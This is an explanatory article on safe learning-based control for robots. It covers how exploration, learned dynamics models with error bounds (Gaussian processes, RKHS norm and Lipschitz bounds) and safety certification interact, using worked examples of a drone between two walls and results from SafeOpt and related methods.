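# Exploration, model learning and safety in learning-based control, and why the three interact

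## Learning to control a machine while it is running

A controller is the program that reads a machine's sensors and sets its motors, often many times a second. Traditionally, an engineer writes down equations for the machine, designs the controller from them and then leaves the controller unchanged. In learning-based control, measurements from the machine also shape the controller, and can keep doing so while the machine runs. Some facts are hard to learn without measuring the machine as it runs, such as how a drone handles with a parcel of unknown weight under it, or how much grip a tyre has on a particular wet road. But an experiment on a moving drone or car can go wrong and damage it.

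*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) traces the subject to two research communities. Control theory starts from a given model of the machine and proves guarantees about its behaviour under known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, starts from data. It adapts more readily to new settings but lacks formal guarantees.

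### A drone that starts by hovering

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) describes a drone that must learn to fly better without ever hitting an obstacle, and that starts without a reliable model of itself. The drone first hovers, which gives it a little data, enough to start flying slowly, at a speed from which it can always stop when an obstacle comes into view. It flies fast only after the slow flights have provided the data to do so.

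Most of the vocabulary of the field fits this picture. At any instant a short list of numbers sums up the drone: position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn. That list is its state. The commands to the rotors are the input. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and input,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where x is the state, u the input and w the noise, meaning gusts and other disturbances that nobody controls. A policy is a rule that chooses the input from the state, u(t) = π(x(t)). Hovering on the spot is one policy and racing down a corridor is another. A constraint is a limit on states or inputs, such as staying clear of the walls or keeping the rotor commands below their maximum. A dynamics model is an estimate of f from data, and for safety purposes it has to come with a statement of how wrong it may be.

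Noise and ignorance of f both make the next state uncertain, but only ignorance of f shrinks as measurements come in. If the drone repeats a flight with identical commands, the gusts will differ, however much data has been collected. Uncertainty from noise is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from ignorance of f is called epistemic. Exploration is worthwhile only because epistemic uncertainty can be reduced.

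Constraints also vary in strictness. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which hold at every step, from probabilistic ones, which hold with a stated probability, and soft ones, which discourage violations, for instance through a penalty in the cost function. Some methods guarantee only that a safety measure will be acceptable on average. Berkenkamp points out that a system can meet its limit in expectation and still break it frequently. A drone flying among walls has to stay within its limit at every step, both during learning and afterwards.

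The drone's problem is also fairly narrow, since everyone agrees that a collision is bad but nobody knows yet which commands lead to one. Berkenkamp separates this problem from the case where the designer has written down the wrong goal, so that the machine would misbehave even with a perfect model.

### Why random trial breaks machines

Unlike this drone, most learning algorithms explore by randomising their actions. They eventually try every action and so find the best ones. A simulator can be reset after a crash, but on hardware the same algorithm will eventually try an action that breaks the machine.

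Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, say that learning a stable two-legged gait usually takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous running on a physical robot. If each interaction carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fall that wrecked the robot, the chance of completing ten million interactions without such a fall would be about e^(−10), or one in 22,000.

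*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing robot systems do all their learning in a simulator or on a fixed set of recordings. Based on more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, the paper recommends starting with a policy trained in simulation, because learning from scratch on the real system would probably be slow and highly unsafe. But simulators are imperfect, and moving to hardware can undo the training. The learned estimates of how good each action is become inaccurate under the real dynamics, and the policy shifts towards actions with inflated estimates. Those actions then take the robot into states where the estimates are even worse.

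Some machines, unlike a drone over a crowd, can be built to withstand random exploration. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot designed this way. Two quite different learning algorithms each taught it to walk from scratch in about an hour, without a policy supplied by a simulator. Even so, the team shortened one algorithm's opening phase of random commands from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because such commands could damage the robot. A leg still broke, and someone repaired it within ten minutes. The safety comes from the hardware, which has large motors for the robot's size, joint limits that prevent self-collision, and 3D-printed parts that are easy to replace.

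Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, dropped the constraint that the machine must not crash while it learns. They built a drone specifically to collide with objects, crashed it 11,500 times, and trained a navigation policy on those crashes and the collision-free parts of the same flights. The policy then steered a drone through clutter and around moving people. Crashes are evidently useful training data, and a controller that must never crash has to learn without them.

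### Three tasks, taken two at a time

*Safe model-based learning for robot control*, a workshop talk by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018), lists three tasks required for safe learning on a real robot. One is to learn a model and understand how the learning behaves; the model's error should be quantifiable and should fall as measurements arrive. Another is to define safety and check the model for it. The third is to acquire data safely. Without any one of these tasks, the problem becomes a more familiar one.

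Without the constraint, the problem is to learn the dynamics and use them. System identification, the standard engineering approach, does this in two stages. Engineers first excite the machine with varied inputs and fit a model, then design a controller from the model. Berkenkamp notes that performance is poor throughout the first stage. The experiment also has to cover the machine's whole range, including regions that the final task never visits. Dual control merges the two stages. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the idea, and *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes a controller that combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the machine to the required state. The same input serves both purposes, which conflict with each other.

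A small calculation shows how. Let the outcome be b·u plus noise, let the target be r, and let the current estimate of b have mean m and variance p. A controller that looks one step ahead minimises the expected squared miss, which, apart from a constant due to the noise, is

(m·u − r)² + p·u².

The best input is u = m·r / (m² + p). With p = 0 this is r/m, the input for a perfectly known machine. With p = m² it is half that, and it keeps shrinking as the uncertainty p grows. But a small input reveals little about b. If b also drifts over time, the estimate gets worse, the next input is even smaller, and the controller gradually stops acting. Ritschel's lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) calls this the turn-off phenomenon and concludes that purely cautious control does not suit machines whose parameters vary freely.

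The remedy is to include the value of information when choosing an input. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, did so for a system with one state, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + c + v(k), where v is noise, a and c are known and b is not. They split the expected cost of the first input into three terms. The deterministic term is the cost along a predicted path that ignores the uncertainty. The caution term rises with the size of the input, because a large input has a very uncertain effect when b is poorly known. The probing term falls with the size of the input, because a large input leaves a better estimate of b for the next step. In one of their cases, a controller that treats its best estimate of b as exact starts with an input of 2.53. Minimising the sum of the three terms gives 1.33, and a search with 10,000 simulated runs per candidate puts the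 optimum at 1.63. Caution outweighs probing in six of their seven cases, including this one.

The exception is the case where the best guess of b is zero. Under that guess the input has no effect, so the guess-based controller applies no input and gets no information about b. Its average cost is 24.10. The controller with the probing term starts at 2.40 and has an average cost of 18.70, compared with 17.60 for the optimum.

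Dual control is hard even in this form, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general. Dual control also doesn't usually include safety constraints. Caution in the sense of Bar-Shalom and Tse penalizes uncertain outcomes, but a large enough gain in information can outweigh the penalty. A safety constraint, such as not hitting a wall, must hold however much the controller could learn by violating it. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) also criticize the field's methods for generally leaving out safety constraints.

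Robust control enforces the safety constraint and uses a model with a stated error, but gathers no data to reduce that error. The designer fixes a set of possible dynamics in advance and looks for a single controller that works for all of them. For linear systems, the theory is mature and computers routinely find such controllers. These controllers are conservative because the set never shrinks. For example, a race car whose controller allows for the slipperiest conceivable road will brake early on every lap of a dry one, no matter how much evidence of good grip its sensors have recorded.

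Updating the error bounds with data from ordinary operation helps somewhat. But Naveed and colleagues observe that this data may not be informative enough, and such passive methods do not determine when a deliberate experiment would be worthwhile. Adaptive control, the older tradition of adjusting a controller's parameters during operation, has a related weakness. Brunke and colleagues note that its parameter estimates need not converge to the true values.

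An algorithm can also collect data safely without a dynamics model. SafeOpt, for example, adjusts a controller's settings between flights and tries only settings that earlier flights indicate will be safe. It estimates from the flight data how well each setting performs.

### A machine with one unknown number

All three tasks fit into a machine small enough to solve by hand. Take the drone again, as a point hovering midway between two walls, each 1 metre away. A trial is one brief sideways command u from rest, after which the drone comes to a stop at

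x = b·u + w

metres from its starting point, and then returns. The number b is the distance that one unit of command buys, and it depends on the payload. The disturbance w is a draught, at most 0.1 in size in either direction. The constraint is |x| ≤ 1. Since every trial begins in the same state, choosing a policy amounts to choosing the single number u. The true b is 1, but the designer knows only that it lies somewhere between 0.5 and 3.

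Some prior knowledge of this sort is necessary. Berkenkamp observes that without any assumptions, even the first input may violate the constraint. In this example, without an upper bound on b, any nonzero command might drive the machine into a wall, and a zero command gives no information about b.

Suppose the designer knows that b = 1. The drone then stops at most |u| + 0.1 metres away, so the constraint requires |u| + 0.1 ≤ 1. The largest safe command is 0.9, which lands the drone between 0.8 and 1.0 metres away. When the model is known, the designer can solve the safety problem with simple arithmetic, without an experiment.

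If b is unknown again and the walls are gone, a trial with a positive command u that ends at x shows that b lies between (x − 0.1)/u and (x + 0.1)/u, because the draught can contribute at most 0.1 in either direction. Naveed and colleagues apply the same logic to a drone with several unknown numbers. Each measurement rules out the values that would need a larger disturbance than the bound allows, and it never rules out the true value, provided the bound is right. In the one-number example, a trial determines b to within 0.1/u. A command of 0.1 leaves an error of up to 1, so it barely narrows the original range. A command of 10 determines b to within 0.01 in a single trial, but it also sends the drone to about 10, roughly nine metres past where the wall was.

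When the walls are back and b is still unknown, neither earlier answer works. The command of 10 is out of the question, and 0.9, which is harmless when b is 1, could carry the drone to 2.8 if b were 3. The designer has to start with a command small enough to be safe for every b in the range, and learn what they can about b from the drone's response.

The controller may apply only commands that its dynamics model shows to be safe. The model is only as precise as the data from earlier trials, and those trials contain only commands that an earlier, less precise model allowed.

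## What a learned model knows about its own errors

For the drone between two walls, the dynamics model is an interval of possible values for b, the distance the drone moves per unit of command. The interval must contain the true b, because the controller checks its commands only against the values inside it. It must also narrow with more trials, or the largest permitted command will never grow.

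On most machines the unknown is a whole function, such as the air resistance on a drone at every speed and tilt. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) covers this case. Its safety proof works with any probabilistic model that has a valid error bound. Its proof that learning finishes in finite time also requires the bound to shrink fast enough with data.

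Noise limits how much a model can learn from data, even about things that more data could in principle settle. Suppose the drone repeats the command u and the draught pushes it 0.1 metres the same way each time. Every repeat then gives the same interval for b, 0.2/u wide. Repetition reliably helps only under the further assumption that the draughts vary independently around zero. Prajapat and colleagues assume that the noise has both a hard limit on its size and an average of zero, but the error bound they guarantee still cannot go below a level proportional to the size of the noise. The model's error can become as small as the user likes at the points where the machine takes measurements. But noise also pushes the machine off its planned path, so it may miss the states where measurements would be informative.

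### Building a Gaussian process

Much of the theory of safe learning uses a Gaussian process as its model. This is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Write f for the unknown function and z for a point, which for a dynamics model means a state together with an input. Before any data arrive, the mean is usually zero everywhere, and the rest of the prior knowledge sits in the kernel k(z, z′), the covariance between f(z) and f(z′). Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe the squared-exponential kernel as the customary choice:

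k(z, z′) = λ · exp(−|z − z′|² / (2ℓ²)).

The variance λ sets how far f typically is from zero. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between the values of f at two points falls as the distance between them grows.

Each measurement is y = f(z) plus normal noise with variance s². After several measurements, the rules for conditioning a normal distribution give a posterior mean μ and a posterior standard deviation σ:

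μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(z).

Here y is the list of measured values, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k(z) is the list of kernel values between z and those points, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μ is the model's best guess and σ is its error bar.

The error bar σ depends on where the measurements were taken, the kernel and the noise level, but not on the measured values y, which appear only in the formula for μ. Even a very surprising value therefore changes μ and leaves σ unchanged, unless someone also revises the kernel.

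The error bar σ also covers only uncertainty about f, not measurement noise. With λ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, one measurement reduces σ at the measured point from 1 to about 0.1, and ten repeats reduce it to about 0.03, but the noise in an eleventh measurement will still have a standard deviation of 0.1.

A single noise-free measurement shows how the prediction μ and its uncertainty σ change with distance from the data. If λ = 1, the measured value is 1, and d is the distance from the measured point in length scales, the formulas reduce to μ = exp(−d²/2) and σ = √(1 − exp(−d²)).

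| Distance d | Best guess μ | Error bar σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

A measurement at a safe point narrows the error bar at untried points within about one length scale. Without this effect, a controller could never judge an untried command, however much safe data it had collected. Two length scales away, the error bar is almost back to 1, its value before any measurement.

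The chosen kernel determines how far a data point's influence extends. If the true length scale is half the assumed one, the point at d = 0.5 is a full length scale away, and its error bar should be 0.80 instead of 0.47. Engineers usually fit ℓ, λ and s² to a subset of the data by maximising the likelihood. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation can get stuck in local optima and give unreliable results.

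### From error bars to a confidence set

If f really were a random draw from the Gaussian process, it would lie within 2σ of μ at any one chosen point with a probability of about 95 per cent. Safety needs more than this. The bound has to hold at all points simultaneously and after every update, and it has to hold for one particular machine, which nobody drew at random from a prior. The usual remedy is to widen the error bars by a multiplier √β:

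|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β · σ(z) for every z.

The confidence set consists of all functions that satisfy this inequality. Prajapat and colleagues require a function to satisfy it after every update so far, so their set can lose members but never regain them. For a machine with n state components they use one Gaussian process per component and the multiplier

√β = B + √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ) ),

which they take from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. With this choice, the probability that the true dynamics ever fall outside the confidence set is at most δ. The determinant measures how much information the data contain. B is an assumed upper limit on the complexity of f.

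Suppose there is one state component, λ = 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and δ = 0.01. After one measurement the multiplier is B + 3.7. After ten measurements at widely separated points it is B + 7.4, but after ten at a single point it is only B + 4.0, because repeats add little information. With one measurement, making δ a hundred times smaller raises the multiplier from B + 3.7 to B + 4.8. Extra certainty therefore adds little to the multiplier, while any increase in B raises it by the same amount.

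The multiplier √β grows with the data, so the confidence set narrows only where σ falls faster than √β rises. Prajapat and colleagues assume that β times the most information obtainable grows more slowly than the number of updates, which holds for the common kernels on a bounded domain. Roughly, each measurement at a point where the bound is still wide must add a minimum amount of information. If the total available information grows too slowly to allow an endless series of such measurements, the machine eventually runs out of reachable points with a wide bound.

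Valid bounds also differ in width. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three of them on a simulated one-state system with partly unknown dynamics and δ = 0.001. The controller succeeded least often with Abbasi-Yadkori's bound and substantially more often with the two newer bounds, even with little data.

### What the norm bound measures

B limits the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), loosely the space of functions built from the kernel. The simplest members are finite sums of kernel bumps, f(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ), and the squared norm of such a sum is ΣΣ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). A function that wiggles quickly needs large coefficients of opposite sign, so its norm is large. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the squared norm as a measure of complexity that rises with high-frequency content.

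In the one-parameter drone example, the function is f(u) = b·u. With the kernel k(u, u′) = u·u′, its norm is |b|, so the designer's upper limit of 3 on b was already a norm bound. That bound has a physical meaning because b is measured in metres per unit of command. With other kernels, the physical meaning of a norm bound is harder to find.

When the measurements contain no noise, the role of B is especially clear. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the bound

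|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ σ(z) · √(B² − ‖μ‖²),

where ‖μ‖ is the norm of the best guess. In the example with one measured value of 1, ‖μ‖ is also 1. Suppose that f must not fall below zero. With B = 2 the bound guarantees this up to 0.54 length scales from the measured point. With B = 10 it does so only up to 0.10 length scales, and with B = 20 up to 0.05. The data and the kernel are the same in all three cases.

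The norm depends on the kernel as well as on f. Wenzel and colleagues list norms for several simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1, under three Matérn kernels of differing smoothness. The norm of sin(2πx) is 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. The function |x| has no slope steeper than 1, and its norm under the roughest kernel is 1.53. Under the two smoother kernels its norm is infinite because of the kink at zero, so no value of B would be valid.

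### When the error bars are wrong

Suppose the drone's designer wrongly assumes that b is at most 0.6. The largest command that appears safe under this assumption is 1.5, since 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 1. The true b is 1, so this command would carry the drone 1.4 to 1.6 metres and crash it into the wall, which is 1 metre away. The crash would disprove the assumption. A first command of 0.8 would also have disproved it, by showing that b is at least 0.75, and the drone would have stopped short of the wall. But both commands are safe under the assumed limit, so the model provides no reason to choose the smaller one.

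If the designer errs in the other direction and allows for a b of up to 30, the largest safe command is 0.03, which moves the drone 3 centimetres while the draught may move it 10. The first trial still brings the upper limit on b below 8. The drone stops being overcautious within a few trials because the same b governs every command. With a squared-exponential kernel, however, each measurement reduces uncertainty only near the input where it was taken, and a B set too high can shrink that region to almost nothing.

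Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured both kinds of failure. They studied SafeOpt, the algorithm that tunes a controller's settings between flights. Its safety depends on the same type of error bound, with the same B, applied to performance as a function of the settings. As far as they know, every implementation before theirs set the multiplier by a rule of thumb instead of computing its theoretical value. They write β for the whole multiplier. In this notation, Berkenkamp's 2016 experiments on tuning a quadrotor's controller used β = 2, and later work used 3 or 4. One reason for using a rule of thumb is that the older theoretical bounds were very wide or hard to compute.

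Error bars with a fixed multiplier of 2 are not guaranteed to contain the true function. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the function fell outside the error bars at one or more points in 27 per cent of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the rate evidently varied widely between functions.

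They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. The last column shows performance, which is the value of the settings SafeOpt finally recommended, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0 and the true optimum is 100 per cent.

| Multiplier | Runs that never start | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
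| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Theory, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Theory, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Theory, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below the 1 per cent that the chosen δ allows. But an engineer has one machine, and if it resembles the worst function, more than one run in eight will violate the constraint. Setting B to the true norm removes the violations, but almost a third of the runs then cannot take a single step. That share rises to two thirds when B is twice the true norm.

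These functions are synthetic, and their norm of 10 makes them a hard test for a multiplier of 2, because the theoretical multiplier is then always above 10. The rule of thumb may be harmless on smoother functions, which would fit the success of the experiments on real robots. Scampicchio and colleagues describe a careful choice of multiplier as typically heuristic and very useful in practice. But choosing carefully usually means adjusting the multiplier after seeing how it works, and an engineer can't do that safely if no violation is acceptable from the first trial on.

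Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer work out B beforehand from ordinary engineering knowledge. Some express the norm as the limit of finer and finer samples of the function, which requires exact values of the unknown function. Others express it as a weighted sum over frequencies, which helps explain what makes the norm large but doesn't give a figure for a particular machine. A deliberately cautious guess doesn't solve the problem either, since nobody can tell whether 20 or 2,000 is cautious. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter version for control engineers, that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on B.

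Later work largely accepts this diagnosis. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable but not overly cautious norm bound as an open problem. One workaround it mentions is to multiply the fitted function's norm by a safety factor above 1, but the engineer still has to guess that factor. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) adds that safety depends heavily on the kernel's settings, such as the length scale, and that earlier work reported safety violations caused by wrong settings.

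Many theorems still assume that B is known. Prajapat and colleagues do so for every component of the dynamics. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about noise but not the assumption that the norm is known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from a known B. As with the one-number drone, every algorithm needs some assumption, so the dispute is about which one an engineer can check.

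### Bounding the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose an upper limit L on the slope of the function, known as a Lipschitz constant, together with an upper limit E on the noise. If a trial at setting x gave the value y, then the true value there is at least y − E, and at another setting x′ it is at least

y − E − L·|x − x′|.

Their algorithm, LoSBO, tries x′ only if this number is above the safety threshold. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try next, but it is not used to decide which settings are safe. Wrong error bars can therefore slow the search but cannot cause a violation, and engineers can tune the multiplier freely. If L and E are correct, the safety guarantee has no failure probability δ.

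In the same experiments, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.02 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9 per cent, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. The experimenters found L by scanning the true function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent, which a real user could not do. SafeOpt received both the same L and the true norm, so the comparison is fair, but the experiments do not show how well LoSBO works when L has to be estimated.

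L has the advantage of a plain meaning. It is the most the outcome can change when the setting changes by one unit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physics or from a detailed simulation. For the one-number drone, the slope of b·u is b, so L and B are the same number. In general they differ. For the usual kernels, a bound on the norm implies some bound on the slope, but a function with a modest slope can have an infinite norm, as |x| does.

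In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that the slope limit and the noise limit are usually unknown too. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* agrees that finding a valid slope limit is not trivial. The slope limit, L, can be estimated from data, but Fiedler and colleagues rule this out here because the trials that produce the data would already have to be safe. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in contrived cases, though they did not see this in their experiments.

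### Estimating the norm from data

The other reply is to keep B and try to learn it. But finite data alone give only a lower bound on the norm. The fitted function has the smallest norm of all functions in the space that pass through the measured points, so the true function's norm is at least as large. It may be much larger if the true function wiggles between those points.

Wenzel and colleagues get around this by extrapolating how the norm of the fitted function grows as the grid of points becomes denser. Theory predicts the form of this growth for kernels of limited smoothness. In the tests where the exact norm was known, their estimated upper limit came within 1 per cent of it and fell below it only once, by about 0.002 per cent. But the method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid over the whole domain. Every point on the grid must be safe to evaluate, so a machine whose safe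 inputs are still being determined cannot supply the data. Their own application meets these requirements because it replaces an existing slow controller with a fast approximation, and a computer can query the slow controller at will.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate B from the few noisy measurements that a safe learner has. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel, all of which fit the measurements so far up to noise. Each function is a finite sum of bumps, so its norm is easy to compute. The algorithm discards a few of the largest norms and takes the largest remaining one as B, or a higher value if a neural network's estimate or the previous step's B exceeds it. As measurements accumulate, the random functions can differ less from one another and the estimate tightens.

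The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. A function is often roughest where the machine is unsafe. For example, if a system multiplies its state by 0.9999 at every step, the state decays toward zero, but if it multiplies by 1.0001, the state grows without bound, so performance changes abruptly between two nearly equal settings. A single norm for the whole domain has to be large enough to account for that jump, even if the controller never goes near it.

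The estimate fell below the true norm for 2 of 200 test functions, well within the 10 per cent that the theorem allows. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt violated the constraint when its assumed norm bound B was 1 and missed the optimum when B was 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without violating the constraint. It also tuned a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, for 30 trials without a violation.

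The theorem behind the estimate assumes that the norm of the unknown function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting, since a real machine is one fixed object and nobody knows the distribution that produced it. Their earlier algorithm, PACSBO, needed a related assumption, that the random functions have on average at least as large a norm as the true one. Both assumptions could fail for a machine rougher than the functions the random generator tends to produce. The 200 test functions are only a weak test of this, because they too were random sums of kernel bumps.

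A more recent method, from *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), drops the norm altogether. It again generates random functions that fit the data, and uses their highest and lowest values at each point directly as the error bars. The user chooses the building blocks of these functions and may include ones with jumps, which the standard kernels handle badly. In one example with 1,000 grid points, the basic theory requires 21,338 random functions, and a refined version requires 1,877. The method tuned the Furuta pendulum in 20 trials without a violation. The guarantee again assumes that the true function behaves like a draw from the user's random generator. It covers each trial separately, at 90 per cent, so even if that assumption holds, it does not rule out a violation somewhere in a run of 20.

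## How the model decides which policies count as safe

If the error bounds hold, the confidence set contains the true dynamics, but it usually contains many others too. A policy that is harmless under some of these dynamics may crash the machine under others. The controller has to choose a policy even though the data don't identify which dynamics are true.

### Certified, truly safe and possibly safe

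Prajapat and colleagues define three sets of policies. Each policy runs for a fixed number of steps, with the machine starting in the safe set. For any noise up to the assumed bound, the policy must keep the machine within its limits throughout and return it to the safe set at the end. A certified policy does this under every dynamics in the confidence set, a truly safe policy under the machine's actual dynamics, and a possibly safe policy under at least one dynamics in the confidence set.

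For the drone between two walls, the three sets are ranges of the command u. The drone's true b is 1, but b is known only to lie between 0.5 and 3.

| Set | Condition on a positive command u | Largest command |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 3u + 0.1 ≤ 1 | 0.3 |
| Truly safe | u + 0.1 ≤ 1 | 0.9 |
| Possibly safe | 0.5u + 0.1 ≤ 1 | 1.8 |

Every certified command is truly safe, and every truly safe command is possibly safe. The same nesting holds for any machine whose true dynamics lie in the confidence set, and the proof takes two lines:

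- A policy that is safe under every dynamics in the set is safe under the true dynamics, because the set contains them.
- A policy that is safe under the true dynamics is safe under at least one member of the set, because the true dynamics are a member.

Measurements move the outer two limits towards the middle one. If they narrow b to between 0.8 and 1.25, the largest certified command rises to 0.72 and the largest possibly safe command falls to 1.125, while the largest truly safe command stays at 0.9.

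Certification requires a single policy that is safe for all the dynamics in the set, not just a safe policy for each. Suppose someone may have wired the motors backwards, so that b is either 1 or −1. The drone is half a metre to the right of the midpoint and must get within 0.2 metres of it with one command. Ignoring the draught, a command of −0.5 works if b is 1, and a command of 0.5 works if b is −1. Each command sends the drone into the wall under the other wiring, so neither is certified.

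The controller runs only certified policies, but the possibly safe set is useful for deciding when to stop learning. The best performance of any possibly safe policy, under its most favourable dynamics, is an upper bound on what any truly safe policy can achieve. Prajapat and colleagues therefore compare this bound with the guaranteed performance of the best certified policy. Their algorithm stops exploring once the two are close, because further learning could then improve performance only slightly.

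### What a safety guarantee covers

The controller may reject a policy that is safe on the real machine, because certification also depends on the data collected so far. A command of 0.8 is safe for the drone from the beginning, but the controller has to reject it while b might still be 3. A rejected policy is known to be unsafe only if it lies outside the possibly safe set. The controller can certify an unsafe policy only if the confidence set doesn't contain the true dynamics, as happened when the designer assumed that b was at most 0.6.

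Guarantees also differ in when they apply. Many reinforcement-learning methods with safety constraints use a constrained Markov decision process, which limits the expected total of something undesirable, such as collisions. Prajapat and colleagues note that these methods typically guarantee safety only for the final policy. One method in their comparison also covers training, but only on average, and someone has to reset the machine between trials. A limit of 0.01 expected collisions per flight, for example, still permits a crash on one flight in a hundred.

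A high probability of safety at each time step can still mean a low probability of safety over the whole run. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) contrasts these two kinds of guarantee. Suppose a controller makes 50 decisions a second and avoids a collision with 99 per cent probability at each one. If the failures were independent, a ten-second flight would be free of collisions with probability 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent.

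A confidence set gives the stronger kind of guarantee, because its failure probability δ covers all updates together. As long as the set contains the true dynamics, certified policies never break a limit, so the risk does not build up with flying time. This guarantee requires a hard bound on the noise, because without one a rare gust could push the drone into a wall even with a perfect model.

### Certifying with an energy that must fall

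A constraint has to hold indefinitely, but a computer can't simulate an endless run. One solution is to find a quantity that shrinks at every step, so that checking a single step from each state is enough. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function, a standard tool of control theory, to do this for learned dynamics.

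A Lyapunov function v gives every state a number, which is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is a good candidate. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it can never climb higher than where it started, and eventually it settles at the bottom. The level set V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c, which for a ball at rest means all points of the bowl up to a certain height. Now suppose that under a policy π the inequality

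v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

holds at every state in V(c) except the goal. Then a machine that starts in V(c) stays there and converges to the goal. Control theorists call a set with this property a region of attraction. If the region also lies within the machine's limits, and the policy's inputs stay within theirs, then V(c) is a safe set and π can serve as its backup policy.

A learned model leaves the next state uncertain, so the next value of v is uncertain too. Berkenkamp and colleagues compute a range for this value, centered on v at the predicted next state. The half-width of the range is the model's error bound multiplied by the steepest slope of v. The certificate requires the top of the range, which is the worst case under the confidence set, to be below the current value v(x).

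A computer can check this only at finitely many states, so it checks a grid and requires an extra margin of decrease to cover the states in between. A finer grid needs a smaller margin but more computation. A drone flying in a vertical plane has six state components, so a grid with 100 values for each would contain a trillion points.

A machine with a single state shows how model error shrinks the certified region. Its state x drifts away from 0 unless a motor pushes it back:

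x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1.

Let the true a be 1.5. The policy applies u = −1.5x, or the motor's full force when that is more than the motor can deliver. Take v(x) = x², which falls whenever the state gets closer to 0. At a positive x with the motor at full force, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2. From 1.9 the machine moves to 1.85, then to 1.78, and so on down to 0, while from 2.1 it moves to 2.15 and never comes back. The true region of attraction therefore runs from −2 to 2.

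If the data show only that a is between 1.4 and 2, the worst case is 2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 1. The certified region is then half as wide as the true one. Narrowing the range to 1.4 to 1.6 moves the boundary out to 1.67.

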